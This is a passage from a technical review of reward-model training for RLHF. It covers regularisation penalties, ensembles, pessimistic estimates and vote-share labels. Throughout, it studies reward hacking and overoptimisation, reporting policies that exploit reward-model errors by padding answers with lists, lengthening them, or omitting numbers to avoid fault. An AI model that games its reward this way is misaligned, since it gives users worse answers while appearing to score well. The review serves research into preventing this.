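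These experiments also provide little evidence about individual annotators. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied every label, so the data contained no lapses of attention or differences in taste. The tests measure how well a reward model transfers to new prompts and writing styles.

#### Less weight on style

In a larger experiment, Hong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on Skywork's public preference data and tested it on RM-Bench. In this benchmark's easy pairs, the better response has the more attractive style, and in its hard pairs, the worse response does. As the weight on the BSR penalty rose from 0 to 0.01, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, but accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%. The reward model relied less on style, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

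The formula may explain why. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the penalty is the square of the weighted sum of their averages. A feature such as length is positive in every response, so a large weight on it pushes the average reward away from zero unless other features cancel it out. A rhyme that appears in one response out of 256 barely changes the average reward. If this is right, BSR mainly discourages reliance on common features and does almost nothing about rare ones, where a single annotator's choice has the most influence.

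The results from policies trained against these reward models are consistent with the same explanation. Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each reward model and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge. The win rate was 8.4% with Skywork's own reward model and 9.0% with BSR, while the average response length fell from 2,180 to 1,337. The 7% gain they report is the relative difference between the two win rates.

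A separate run used UltraFeedback prompts and treated ArmoRM's score as the true reward. That score levelled off halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with BSR. This is the best evidence that BSR reduces overoptimisation, though it comes from one pair of 3-billion-parameter reward models and one small policy.

Centring seems to have been less useful in *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which looked for the best way to build reward models that judge responses to both images and text. The team tested a penalty on the squared sum of the winner's and loser's rewards, using a 7-billion-parameter model and about 200,000 comparisons. In describing the final model, they credit a two-layer reward head and carefully chosen data but do not mention the penalty, which suggests that it brought too little benefit to keep. By contrast, replacing the usual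 single linear layer with two layers and a non-linear function raised accuracy on one benchmark from 71.2% to 76.5%.

The two findings are compatible. *BaseReward* centred rewards within each pair, whereas BSR centres them within each batch, and it used different data and tests. BSR's benefit on RM-Bench also does not appear in overall accuracy.

### Graded preferences and unbounded rewards

When annotators also record how strongly they prefer a response, the grades can limit some margins without any penalty on rewards. Afsharrad and colleagues model the grades with thresholds. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The model learns six thresholds that divide the possible margins into seven intervals, and the probability of a grade is

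σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d).

In an invented example, the three positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The grade "slightly better" is most probable at a margin of 1, halfway between the first two thresholds, so a lone comparison with that grade gives a margin of 1. The next grade gives 2.25. The top grade, "significantly better", has no upper threshold. Its probability is σ(d − 3), which keeps rising with the margin d, so a lone comparison with that grade still gives an infinite margin. The reward models in the earlier memorisation experiments were especially prone to memorising strongly held preferences.

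Learning the thresholds together with the rewards creates a further problem. By Theorem 3.1 in the same paper, if a model places every training comparison in its correct interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by any number greater than 1 lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as that number grows, so no finite solution is best.

Afsharrad and colleagues respond by applying a squared penalty to the thresholds rather than the rewards, which limits the rewards indirectly. If the thresholds stay put, a general increase in rewards would push many mild preferences into intervals that are too high, raising the loss on those comparisons. The mild grades therefore fix the overall scale, but they can't limit the reward for a rare feature that appears only in a comparison with the top grade.

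In the experiments without the penalty, thresholds grew throughout training and rewards moved towards extremes on both training and evaluation data. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or 1, rewards on evaluation data settled between about 0 and 2 for preferred responses and between −1 and −2 for rejected ones.

They also measured the size of the model's ranking errors. On RewardBench, a reward model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with an average margin of 3.8 and some margins as high as 20. The model with thresholds ranked 282 pairs wrongly, with an average margin of 0.5 and none above 2.5.

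Part of that reduction comes from the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten would also shrink the errors tenfold, but the optimal policy would stay the same if the developer made the KL penalty ten times weaker. Nothing limited the scale of the ordinary model's rewards over several passes through fewer than 9,000 comparisons, and the researchers chose which version to keep by its accuracy, which doesn't depend on scale. A fairer comparison would divide each model's wrong margins by its typical correct margin. The fall in the number of errors doesn't depend on scale, and it suggests that the grades contain information missing from a record of wins and losses.

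### Near-duplicate responses

Squared penalties have a side effect when a dataset contains many versions of the same response. Suppose response A beats response B in one comparison, which gives a margin of 2.1 at λ = 0.1. Now add copies of B, each with its own reward, its own penalty and its own loss to A. With m copies in total, the margin satisfies

d × (1 + e^d) = (m + 1)/λ.

Two copies give 2.4 and ten give 3.4. The model would treat the extra comparisons as additional evidence for A even if they all came from one annotator who saw almost the same text ten times.

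Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the standard penalised estimate is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. They propose weighting each response according to how many similar ones the dataset contains. With w(A) as the weight of response A, the method minimises

sum over pairs of w(A) × w(B) × loss(A, B) + (λ/2) × sum over responses of w(A) × r(A)².

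Exact copies show why this works. If two copies of B share its original weight equally, their two comparisons with A together count as much as the original comparison did, and their two penalties together count as much as the original penalty. The margin therefore returns to 2.1, as it would with any number of copies sharing that weight equally.

Their theorem extends this to responses that are close but not identical. When a near-duplicate of an existing response is added, the change in the learned rewards tends to zero as the new response approaches the existing one. The ordinary penalised estimate does not have this guarantee.

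Which responses count as "close" depends on the distance measure the developer chooses. A measure based on wording might treat "I recommend surgery" and "I do not recommend surgery" as near-duplicates, although the difference would matter greatly to a patient. A measure based on meaning might fail to distinguish a blunt reply from a warm one. The guarantee is useful only if annotators would judge close responses alike.

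The weighting prevents a common kind of response from dominating the estimate, which is a different problem from chance error. If ten annotators each preferred A to a slightly different version of B, the method would count their choices as a single comparison, even though their agreement is good evidence. A rhyming reply unlike anything else in the dataset would keep its full weight. The method works best when the developer already has a reliable estimate of how many people prefer each response.

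### Keeping the language model's general features

Penalties on rewards apply to the network's output, but reward training can also damage the features from which that output is computed. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the winner's hidden state along the final layer's weights and the loser's in the opposite direction. Those weights usually start random, so the first training steps move the language model's representations in an arbitrary direction. Later steps favour whatever features separate winners from losers in the training data, and the loss does nothing to preserve the others.

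Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the language model's original output layer next to the new reward layer. Both layers read the same hidden states, and the model trains on a mixture of two losses:

(1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text-generation loss.

In one version, the text-generation loss trains the model to predict the words of the preferred response. To keep both this loss and the reward loss low, the model has to retain enough general information about language in its hidden states to continue a text.

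Preserving general features could limit what the reward model learns from an odd comparison, such as one where a rhyming response won. If the features stay intact, a training step on that comparison affects the reward for every feature that distinguishes the winner from the loser, and other comparisons can then correct most of those effects. If the hidden states are free to change, the network can develop a feature that does little except recognise that one response.

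Yang and colleagues report that their reward models were much more accurate on several kinds of data unlike the training set, and that policies trained against them overoptimised less. The method therefore addresses unfamiliar responses more directly than label smoothing does. But it does not limit the size of rewards, so the weight on a rare feature such as the rhyme can still grow without bound. A developer could combine the method with weight decay to address both problems. Better transfer to new prompts and responses may not bring better transfer to new annotators, because a taste shared by a few prolific annotators can depend on general features.

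*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) also uses the language model's knowledge, in this case its next-token probabilities. An annotator's choice applies to a whole response and does not show which part made the difference. The method therefore scores the response after each token and penalises sudden changes in the score where the next token was highly predictable.

A short derivation shows the reasoning. Let the value of an unfinished response be the average reward of all its possible continuations. If the model would write the actual next token with probability p, adding that token changes the value by

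(1 − p) × (value with this token − average value with any other token).

When the two values differ by 10, the score should change by only 0.1 if p is 0.99, but it can change by 9 if p is 0.1. A reward model that gives a large bonus for a routine closing phrase breaks this rule, and the penalty corrects it.

The paper reports higher accuracy on RewardBench, better results when the reward model picks the best of several responses, and better policies when developers use its preferences for DPO. The method seems less suited to the failure at issue here. An odd response usually contains tokens to which the language model assigns low probability, such as an unexpected rhyme, and the penalty allows the score to jump at those tokens.

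## Ensembles of reward models, and the effect on the trained policy

A high score from a reward model does not show whether a thousand comparisons support it or only one. A developer can look for evidence of this by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and checking where they disagree. If only one model gives an odd response an extreme reward, a cautious rule for combining the scores can keep the policy from learning to produce that response.

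### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules. The first takes the mean of the models' rewards, the second takes the minimum, and the third computes

mean − λ × variance.

The variance is the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

Suppose five reward models all give an ordinary response a reward of 1. Four of them give a rhyming response 0, but the fifth has memorised a single comparison that a rhyming response won, and gives it 10. The table shows the combined reward for the rhyming response in this case, and in a second case where all five models overrate it, giving it 10, 9, 11, 10 and 10.

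| Rule | One model errs | All five err |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 10 |
| Median | 0 | 10 |
| Minimum | 0 | 9 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −6 | 9.8 |

When only one of the five models errs, averaging their rewards still ranks the rhyming response above the ordinary one, but its reward lead shrinks from 9 to 1. For a policy with β = 1, that smaller lead multiplies the response's odds by 2.7 instead of about 8,100. The other rules rank the rhyming response below the ordinary one, but no rule helps when all five models err.

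Cautious rules can also undervalue good responses. If four models correctly give an excellent response 5 and the fifth gives it −1, the minimum ranks it below the ordinary response. The variance rule with λ = 0.5 does the same, because the mean is 3.8 and the variance is 5.76, which gives a score of 3.8 − 0.5 × 5.76 = 0.92.

Taking the minimum or median across the ensemble also requires the models' rewards to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not set. If one model scores every response 20 points lower than the others, the minimum always comes from that model, even when it is the faulty one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds the centring penalty described in the previous section.

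### Averaging weights and sharing a network

Five separate reward models take five times the memory and computation of one. WARM (Ramé et al., 2024) avoids this by averaging the parameters of several trained reward models into one network. *PIRA* (2025) credits weight averaging with smoother rewards and more stability on unfamiliar data, and *UMM-RM* (2025) also describes it as more reliable on such data. These one-line summaries of earlier work add no new tests.

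For models that differ only in a final linear layer, averaging weights gives the same rewards as averaging scores. In deeper networks, averaging weights can further suppress a feature that few of the models learned. Suppose one of five models detects rhymes with an internal weight u and passes the result to the reward with a weight v, so a rhyme earns u × v. The other four have zeros in both places. Averaging the scores gives uv/5, but averaging the weights gives (u/5) × (v/5) = uv/25. A bonus of 10 falls to 2 when scores are averaged and to 0.4 when weights are averaged. If all five models learned the same u and v, neither method reduces the bonus.

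This calculation assumes that the networks keep the same feature in the same place, which is plausible only if they started from the same language model. The averaged network also gives a single score, so the developer can no longer take the minimum of several scores or measure how much they disagree.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes another way to save memory, in which the members share one Transformer (the main body of the language model) but have separate final layers. A second version also gives each member its own small added matrices (LoRA). *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which the LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking, where the policy exploits a reward model's errors. This is consistent with the problem of overfitting, because if a shared Transformer learns a feature that recognises one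 memorised response, every final layer can use it.

### Errors that every model shares

Developers often train all the members on the same comparisons and vary only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. With free scores, this gives no protection against a lone win. If the margin starts at d₀ instead of zero, the earlier formula for its growth becomes

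d + e^d = d₀ + e^(d₀) + s.

Reward models that start at rewards of −1, 0 and 1 all reach about 6.9 at a training time of 1,000, and differ by less than 0.01. With more training they agree more closely, but the reward still depends on one annotator's choice.

Neural networks can differ more from one another. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and used them to score four sets of test responses. The average variance between models was above 4 on every set, a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this variance may come from the models' arbitrary zero points rather than real disagreement.

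Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can reveal. Suppose each of k models has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. Then

variance of the mean's error = σ² × [1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k],

average disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k.

Averaging five reward models reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single model's if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), and the models then disagree a great deal. If their errors are identical (ρ = 1), averaging does not reduce the error and the models never disagree, so low disagreement can accompany a large error.

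The scores alone are not enough to determine whether the reward models in an ensemble are all correct or all share the same error. If every model overrates a response by 10 points, the scores are the same as if the response were 10 points better and every model were right. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as further human judgements or a program that checks the answer.

By the same formula, an ensemble of k models with correlation ρ is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent models. When Afrin and Shihab tested existing reward models from three families, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

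### Training members on different comparisons

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) gave each comparison a weight of either 2 or 0 in each model, with equal probability. About half of the models therefore never train on a given comparison and cannot be affected by it. In an ensemble of five, the chance that all five train on it is 1 in 32, so the minimum reward would nearly always be taken over at least one model that has not memorised the result. However, the models that keep the comparison count it twice, and the mean reward still contains about half of the error.

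Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving found the ensemble's estimated uncertainty to be only weakly related to the model's errors, and that collecting labels where models disagreed worked no better than choosing at random. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving attributed these results to all the ensemble members starting from the same pretrained language model.

Reward models differ less when their training data differ less. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained five small reward models, each on a random 90% of HH, so 59% of the comparisons would have been in all five training sets. The probabilities the models gave to test comparisons had an average standard deviation of only 0.039, which near even odds corresponds to about 0.16 in the reward margin.

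Splitting the data by annotator would help reveal individual tastes that a random split could hide. If a developer divided HH's comparisons among five models at random, each model would receive nearly 300 from the average annotator, perhaps enough for all five to learn that person's taste. If the developer divided the annotators instead, only one model would be trained on that person's comparisons. If that person preferred short answers, the models would then disagree about length, unless annotators in the other groups shared the preference.

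Each model would have only a fifth of the data, and the developer would need to know who made each comparison, which HH does not record. Coste and colleagues avoided splitting the data even at random, because models trained on less data had a higher validation loss. Taking the minimum of the models' scores would also let any one group of annotators veto a response that the others like.

This design does not seem to have been tested directly on language models. The closest experiment, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), fitted eight reward models together so that the share of models favouring each response in a pair would match the share of annotators who chose it. When all eight models ranked 100 responses to each of 50 unfamiliar prompts, their rankings differed. This suggests that ensemble members can represent different tastes, but the method did not assign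 annotators to models, and it was meant to represent disagreement rather than guard against error.

*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) addresses the influence of single data points more directly. It takes a weighted average of several models, giving the most weight to the one with the highest confidence about a response. Confidence is measured by how far the model's internal representation of the response lies from a fixed default. This weighting could instead increase the influence of a lone comparison, since a model that has memorised a response may well have the highest confidence about it.

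### Pessimistic estimates

A developer can also penalise uncertainty with a formula instead of an ensemble. Pessimistic maximum likelihood estimation fits rewards as usual and then lowers each one, by more when less evidence supports it. Zhu and colleagues trace the approach to earlier work on choosing actions by a lower confidence bound, the bottom of the range in which the true value probably lies.

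In the earlier three-option example, take option 1 as the reference point and let m be the number of times annotators compared another option with it. A simple version of the estimate is

pessimistic margin = estimated margin − c/√m.

The division by √m follows from sampling error. If an option wins with probability p, the standard error of its estimated margin is roughly 1/√(m × p(1 − p)).

This fails if rewards are unbounded. When option 3 wins its only comparison, its estimated margin is infinite, and subtracting c leaves it infinite. That would explain why the pessimistic estimate overfitted as badly as the ordinary one in Zhu and colleagues' simulation, described earlier.

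Suppose instead that the developer limits margins to between −4 and 4. Then p(1 − p) is at least 0.018, so c = 7.5 covers one standard error in the worst case. Option 3's margin over option 1 falls from 4 to −3.5, while option 2's margin, which is based on a thousand comparisons, falls only from −1.0 to −1.24. Both margins are negative, so option 1 correctly comes first.

The limit has to be fairly tight. With margins of up to 10, the same calculation gives c = 148. Even an option with a thousand comparisons then loses 4.7 points, which is more than most real differences in quality. In a neural network, the developer must also replace the count m with some measure of how much evidence the training data contain about a response's features.

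An ensemble can supply a similar lower bound without counting. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies this idea to DPO. Each trained policy implies a reward for every response, and the method centres these rewards and takes the lowest. As with any ensemble, a response supported by a single comparison gets a low bound only if some members give it a low reward.

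### A reward model as the judge

Testing whether any of this improves the policy requires knowing the true quality of responses that no annotator has seen. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design behind the tests of iterative data smoothing described earlier, in which a large reward model's scores count as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then trained policies against the proxies. They could then use the gold model to score as many of the policies' responses as they liked.

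Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They used 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of them for validation, and always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one. With D as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

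best-of-n: D × (a − bD),

reinforcement learning: D × (a − b log D),

with different constants a and b in each case. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at D = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers fitted it on values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat guessing. In one check, making four passes through the comparisons instead of one did not change the gold reward, while using four times as much data raised it substantially. This is limited evidence that repeated passes are harmless, because the gold model's labels, unlike human annotators', contained no lapses of attention to memorise.

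Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require inconsistent annotators. Gao and colleagues' analysis also suggests what kind of error it does require. If a proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero, then

expected true reward = proxy reward × T/(T + E),

where T is the variance of the true reward and E the variance of the error. With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy reward is real. True quality never falls, so errors of this kind cannot produce the decline that the researchers observed.

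Memorising a single comparison produces a different kind of error, which is close to zero for nearly all responses but very large for a few. Most of the highest-scored responses may then score highly because of this error, and selecting them can lower true quality.

### Ensembles and the trained policy

Coste and colleagues used the same design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained five proxy models on identical data for five epochs, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped.

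In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, using a single reward model led to overoptimisation, while using the ensemble's minimum or the variance rule did not. Using the mean also prevented overoptimisation with clean labels, but not with flipped ones. For proxy reward models with 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. These percentages depend on the gold model's arbitrary zero point, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence.

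In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and a small KL penalty, with a coefficient (1/β in the notation used here) of 0.01, removed the rest. Without an ensemble, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final reward. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty only worked like early stopping, in that the gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty.

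The models' disagreement helps explain the difference between the rules. With flipped labels, the variance between models grew about 2.5 times while the policy trained against their mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule. The policy trained on the mean was apparently finding responses that some models scored too highly.

These results are more encouraging than the free-score calculation, because all five models saw the same flipped labels but seem to have generalised from them in different ways. However, random flips do not simulate an annotator's stable taste.

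Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then compare ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model against ensembles whose members came from different ones.

When a single reward model chose the best of several summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and 90% for ensembles whose members had different ones. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum did worse overall. In reinforcement learning, quality fell most often with single models and least often with ensembles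 whose members had different pretrained models, but ensembles did not prevent this entirely.

All members of the ensemble shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the ensemble policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries became twice as long. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to fault. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had begun to produce outputs on which all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

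The measured decline in quality was greater with PaLM 2 as the judge than with the larger reward model. PaLM 2 is a language model that had not been trained on these comparisons. A judge trained on the same annotators' choices may share the errors it is supposed to detect.

In the most recent test, which is smaller, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems, where a program could check the result. On 120 test problems, choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the best single model, chosen in advance. The minimum and the variance-style penalty each reached 10.8%, but no rule differed reliably from the mean. Using five models gained 2.8 percentage points over the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The small language model that wrote the answers was correct on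 only 3% of attempts, so few comparisons could show a difference.

The tests support using an ensemble more clearly than they support any particular rule for combining the models' scores. The cautious rules helped most in tests with many flipped labels, where chance error was the main problem.

### Variation between annotators

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether annotators' inconsistency contributes to overoptimisation. They prompted commercial language models to act as annotators, using 13 combinations of model, instructions and examples, and flipped 25% of the models' choices at random. If these flips were the only source of disagreement, two judgements of the same pair would match 62.5% of the time, not far from the 68% in the small human study described earlier.

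The researchers trained policies from a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of preferences. With human comparisons and with the 13 noisy annotators, quality rose and then fell as the learned reward increased. With a single GPT-4 annotator and no flipped preferences, quality did not fall. This annotator was also far more consistent, as its judgements differed from the majority of three others in about 10% of cases, compared with 35% for humans and 43% for the noisy annotators.

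This comparison changes both the number of annotators and the amount of noise. In a finer test in the same paper, overoptimisation was strongest with both but also seemed to occur with noise alone. Differences between annotators may therefore make the problem worse without being necessary for it.

A second problem is that the single GPT-4 annotator both provided the training preferences and judged the trained policy, so any overfitting to its idiosyncrasies would have looked like quality in the evaluation.

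In a separate comparison, human judges preferred the policy trained on GPT-4's consistent choices to a reference model 50% of the time. They preferred the policy trained with the noisy annotators 43% of the time, and the model before any preference training 44% of the time. That much noise removed the whole benefit of preference training, though the researchers compared only one version of each policy.

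### Reward-model accuracy and policy quality

Developers usually choose between reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues expected two models with the same validation loss to be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

Reward models with similar accuracy can still disagree about which response is best. Among Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models, the largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. Some of those disagreements may have been between nearly equal responses, but the models' scores also diverged further as policies were trained against them. In the tests of iterative data smoothing described earlier, reward models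 of similar accuracy also produced different policies.

A reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to the harm its errors cause, because that harm depends on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a reward model ranks every response correctly except one bad response, which it places first and which the policy produces once in 10,000 attempts. The model ranks about 99.98% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-16 sampling with this model picks the bad response in 0.16% of cases, but best-of-12,500 picks it in 71%.

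A more useful test would therefore score the responses that a reward model ranks highest, using judges who had no part in its training.

### Bounding rewards during policy training

If a reward model still gives extreme scores, the developer can limit them before using them to train the policy. One method, clipping, sets any reward above a chosen maximum to that maximum and any reward below a chosen minimum to that minimum.

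The one-in-10,000 response from the earlier table has a reward of 11, against 1 for every alternative. At β = 1, it makes up 69% of the policy's output. If the developer clips rewards at 2, its advantage falls from 10 to 1 and its share falls to 0.03%. But clipping also gives all responses with rewards above 2 the same reward, so the policy cannot learn to prefer the best of them.

A sigmoid limits rewards but, in theory, never makes different rewards exactly equal. The policy trains on σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the reward of a typical response. Suppose a typical response has a reward of 1, a good one has 3, and an odd one is wrongly given 10. With r₀ = 1, these become 0.50, 0.88 and almost 1.00. The odd response's lead over the good one falls from 7 to 0.12, while the good response's lead over the typical one falls from 2 to 0.38. A stronger KL penalty would weaken both leads in the same proportion,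 so the sigmoid can limit extreme rewards while keeping more of the useful signal.

The odd response still ranks first. If the developer weakens the KL penalty to make up for the smaller rewards, the problem returns. With clipping at 2, setting β = 10 brings the one-in-10,000 response back to 69% of the output. Best-of-n sampling does not benefit from the sigmoid, because it uses only the order of the rewards. To change that order, the developer has to change the reward model or collect more judgements of responses like the odd one.

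## Collecting more labels and modelling who gave them

More judgements can show whether anyone else likes the odd response. Suppose 30% of people prefer it to the alternative. The probability that it wins is 0.30 with one randomly chosen annotator, 0.16 with a majority vote of five and 0.10 with a majority vote of nine. Majority voting makes such wins rarer, but it doesn't make the fitted margin less extreme when they occur. If the developer records only the winner, a 3–2 vote looks the same as a 5–0 vote, and either one pushes an unconstrained margin to infinity.

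The share of votes is a more informative label. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats it as an estimate of the probability that a person prefers the response. If scores are unconstrained, a vote of k to m gives a margin of log(k/m), which is 0.4 for 3–2 and 1.4 for 4–1. Only a unanimous vote still gives an infinite margin, and five random annotators unanimously choose the response that 30% of people prefer just 0.2% of the time. A developer can make these margins finite by adding one imaginary vote to each side. The margin is then 0.7 after a single vote and 1.8 after a 5–0 vote, so it also reflects how many people judged the pair.

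### Many pairs or many votes

Collecting repeated votes on the same pairs leaves less of the budget for new ones. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) simulates one vote per item against five, so 1,250 judgements cover either 1,250 items or 250. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. At those prices, one judgement on each of HH's 169,352 pairs would cost about $17,000 to $119,000, and five on each would cost about $85,000 to $593,000.

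Which choice is better depends on how often the feature in question appears. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people choose a sympathetic response over an unsympathetic one. Let P be the variance in average support from one pair to another, and C the variance of a single vote around its pair's average. With n pairs and v votes on each, all from different people, the variance of the estimate is

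P/n + C/(nv) = (vP + C)/B,

where B = nv is the total number of judgements. For a fixed B, this is lowest at v = 1. With P = 0.04 and C = 0.21, collecting five votes per pair instead of one raises the variance by 64%. But if the feature appears in only one pair, as with the rhyming reply in earlier examples, n is stuck at 1 and the variance is P + C/v. Extra votes are then the only way to reduce chance error, short of writing new responses that rhyme.

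A simulation in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) supports spreading votes across many pairs when the same items recur. It ranked 100 objects from 4,000 judgements by annotators of mixed reliability. The Bradley–Terry model ordered 85% of object pairs correctly when each judgement covered a randomly sampled pair. Accuracy fell to 80% with ten judgements on each of 400 pairs, and to 75% with twenty on each of 200. Each object appeared in about 80 comparisons in the first design, so the model could average out errors without repeating a pair. In RLHF, the same response rarely recurs, though features shared by many responses do.

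However, adding more pairs does not always help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily.

A developer can also decide where to collect extra votes as training proceeds. Chen and colleagues chose each new pair and annotator by how much they expected the answer to reduce uncertainty about the ranking and the annotator's reliability. They report reaching 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labelling cost. That is an accuracy of about 63%, compared with a best of about 70% and 50% for guessing. In RLHF, a natural target for extra votes would be responses that receive high rewards but resemble few others in the training data.

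### What vote shares teach a reward model

Training on every vote separately has the same optimum as training on the vote share, provided each pair has the same number of votes. *Diverging Preferences* compared training on every vote with training on majority labels. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability the reward model gave to its favoured response fell from 0.79 with majority labels to 0.67 with every vote. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58. HelpSteer2 showed the same pattern, with smaller falls.

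So vote shares made the models less confident on agreed pairs as well as contested ones, and the margins for the two kinds of pair stayed similar. A soft label records how people split on one training pair. To have suitably low confidence on a new contested pair, the model has to predict the disagreement from the text alone.

Vote shares also require more than one annotator per comparison, which many datasets lack. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* used one dataset in which most comparisons had a single annotator, and had to discard those comparisons.

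### Synthetic judgements in "Beyond the Binary"

Language models can supply the missing votes at low cost. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used them to estimate how much people would disagree about pairs that only one annotator had judged. The paper distinguishes two kinds of subjectivity. A prompt may allow several correct answers, as a request for a poem does, or the two responses may be paraphrases that few people could tell apart.

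They asked Llama-3 70B Instruct to judge each training pair ten times, sampling its answers so that they could vary. If j of the n judgements favour the first response, the margin term is

m = |j − n/2| / (n/2).

The margin m is 0 when the synthetic judges split 5–5, 0.6 when they split 8–2 and 1 when they are unanimous. The reward model trains on the loss −log σ(d − m), where d is the recorded winner's reward minus the loser's. The more the judges agree, the further apart the model has to push the two rewards.

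To test the method, the researchers took 25 examples from each of six datasets, four of which had supplied the training data. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The researchers averaged these estimates and measured how well the averages correlated with the predictions of two reward models.

| Test examples | Without the margin term | With the margin term |
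|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers, familiar datasets | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Several correct answers, unfamiliar datasets | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| One correct answer, familiar datasets | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| One correct answer, unfamiliar datasets | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Distinguishable responses | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Paraphrases | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The original reward model did much worse on prompts with several correct answers, as Padmakumar and colleagues expected. Paraphrases did not cause a similar problem, perhaps because a reward model gives similar scores to similar texts. The margin term helped most on subjective prompts from unfamiliar datasets, and nearly all the gain on unfamiliar data came from PRISM.

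These results are encouraging but weak. With only 34 subjective examples from unfamiliar datasets, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.15, which is larger than the gain. The researchers downloaded the original model but trained the new one themselves and searched for a good learning rate, so the margin term may not explain the whole difference. The target was also three people's guesses about a population rather than the population's votes.

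The loss itself does not prevent extreme rewards, although the paper describes it as regularisation. When a pair has been compared only once, widening the reward margin in favour of the winner always lowers the loss. At a training time of 1,000, a margin that can change without constraint reaches 6.9 with m = 0 and 7.9 with m = 1. The method pushes rewards apart less strongly for contested pairs than for agreed ones, but never less strongly than the ordinary loss does.

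The absolute value in the formula also causes a problem when the synthetic judges disagree with the annotator. Suppose one annotator preferred a bizarre response and all ten synthetic judges preferred the other. Then m = 1, and training pushes the bizarre response's reward up harder than if the judges had been evenly split. A developer could avoid this by pooling the votes. One human vote against ten synthetic ones gives a soft label of 1/11 for the bizarre response, and a margin of −2.3.

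#### Whether synthetic judges disagree as people do

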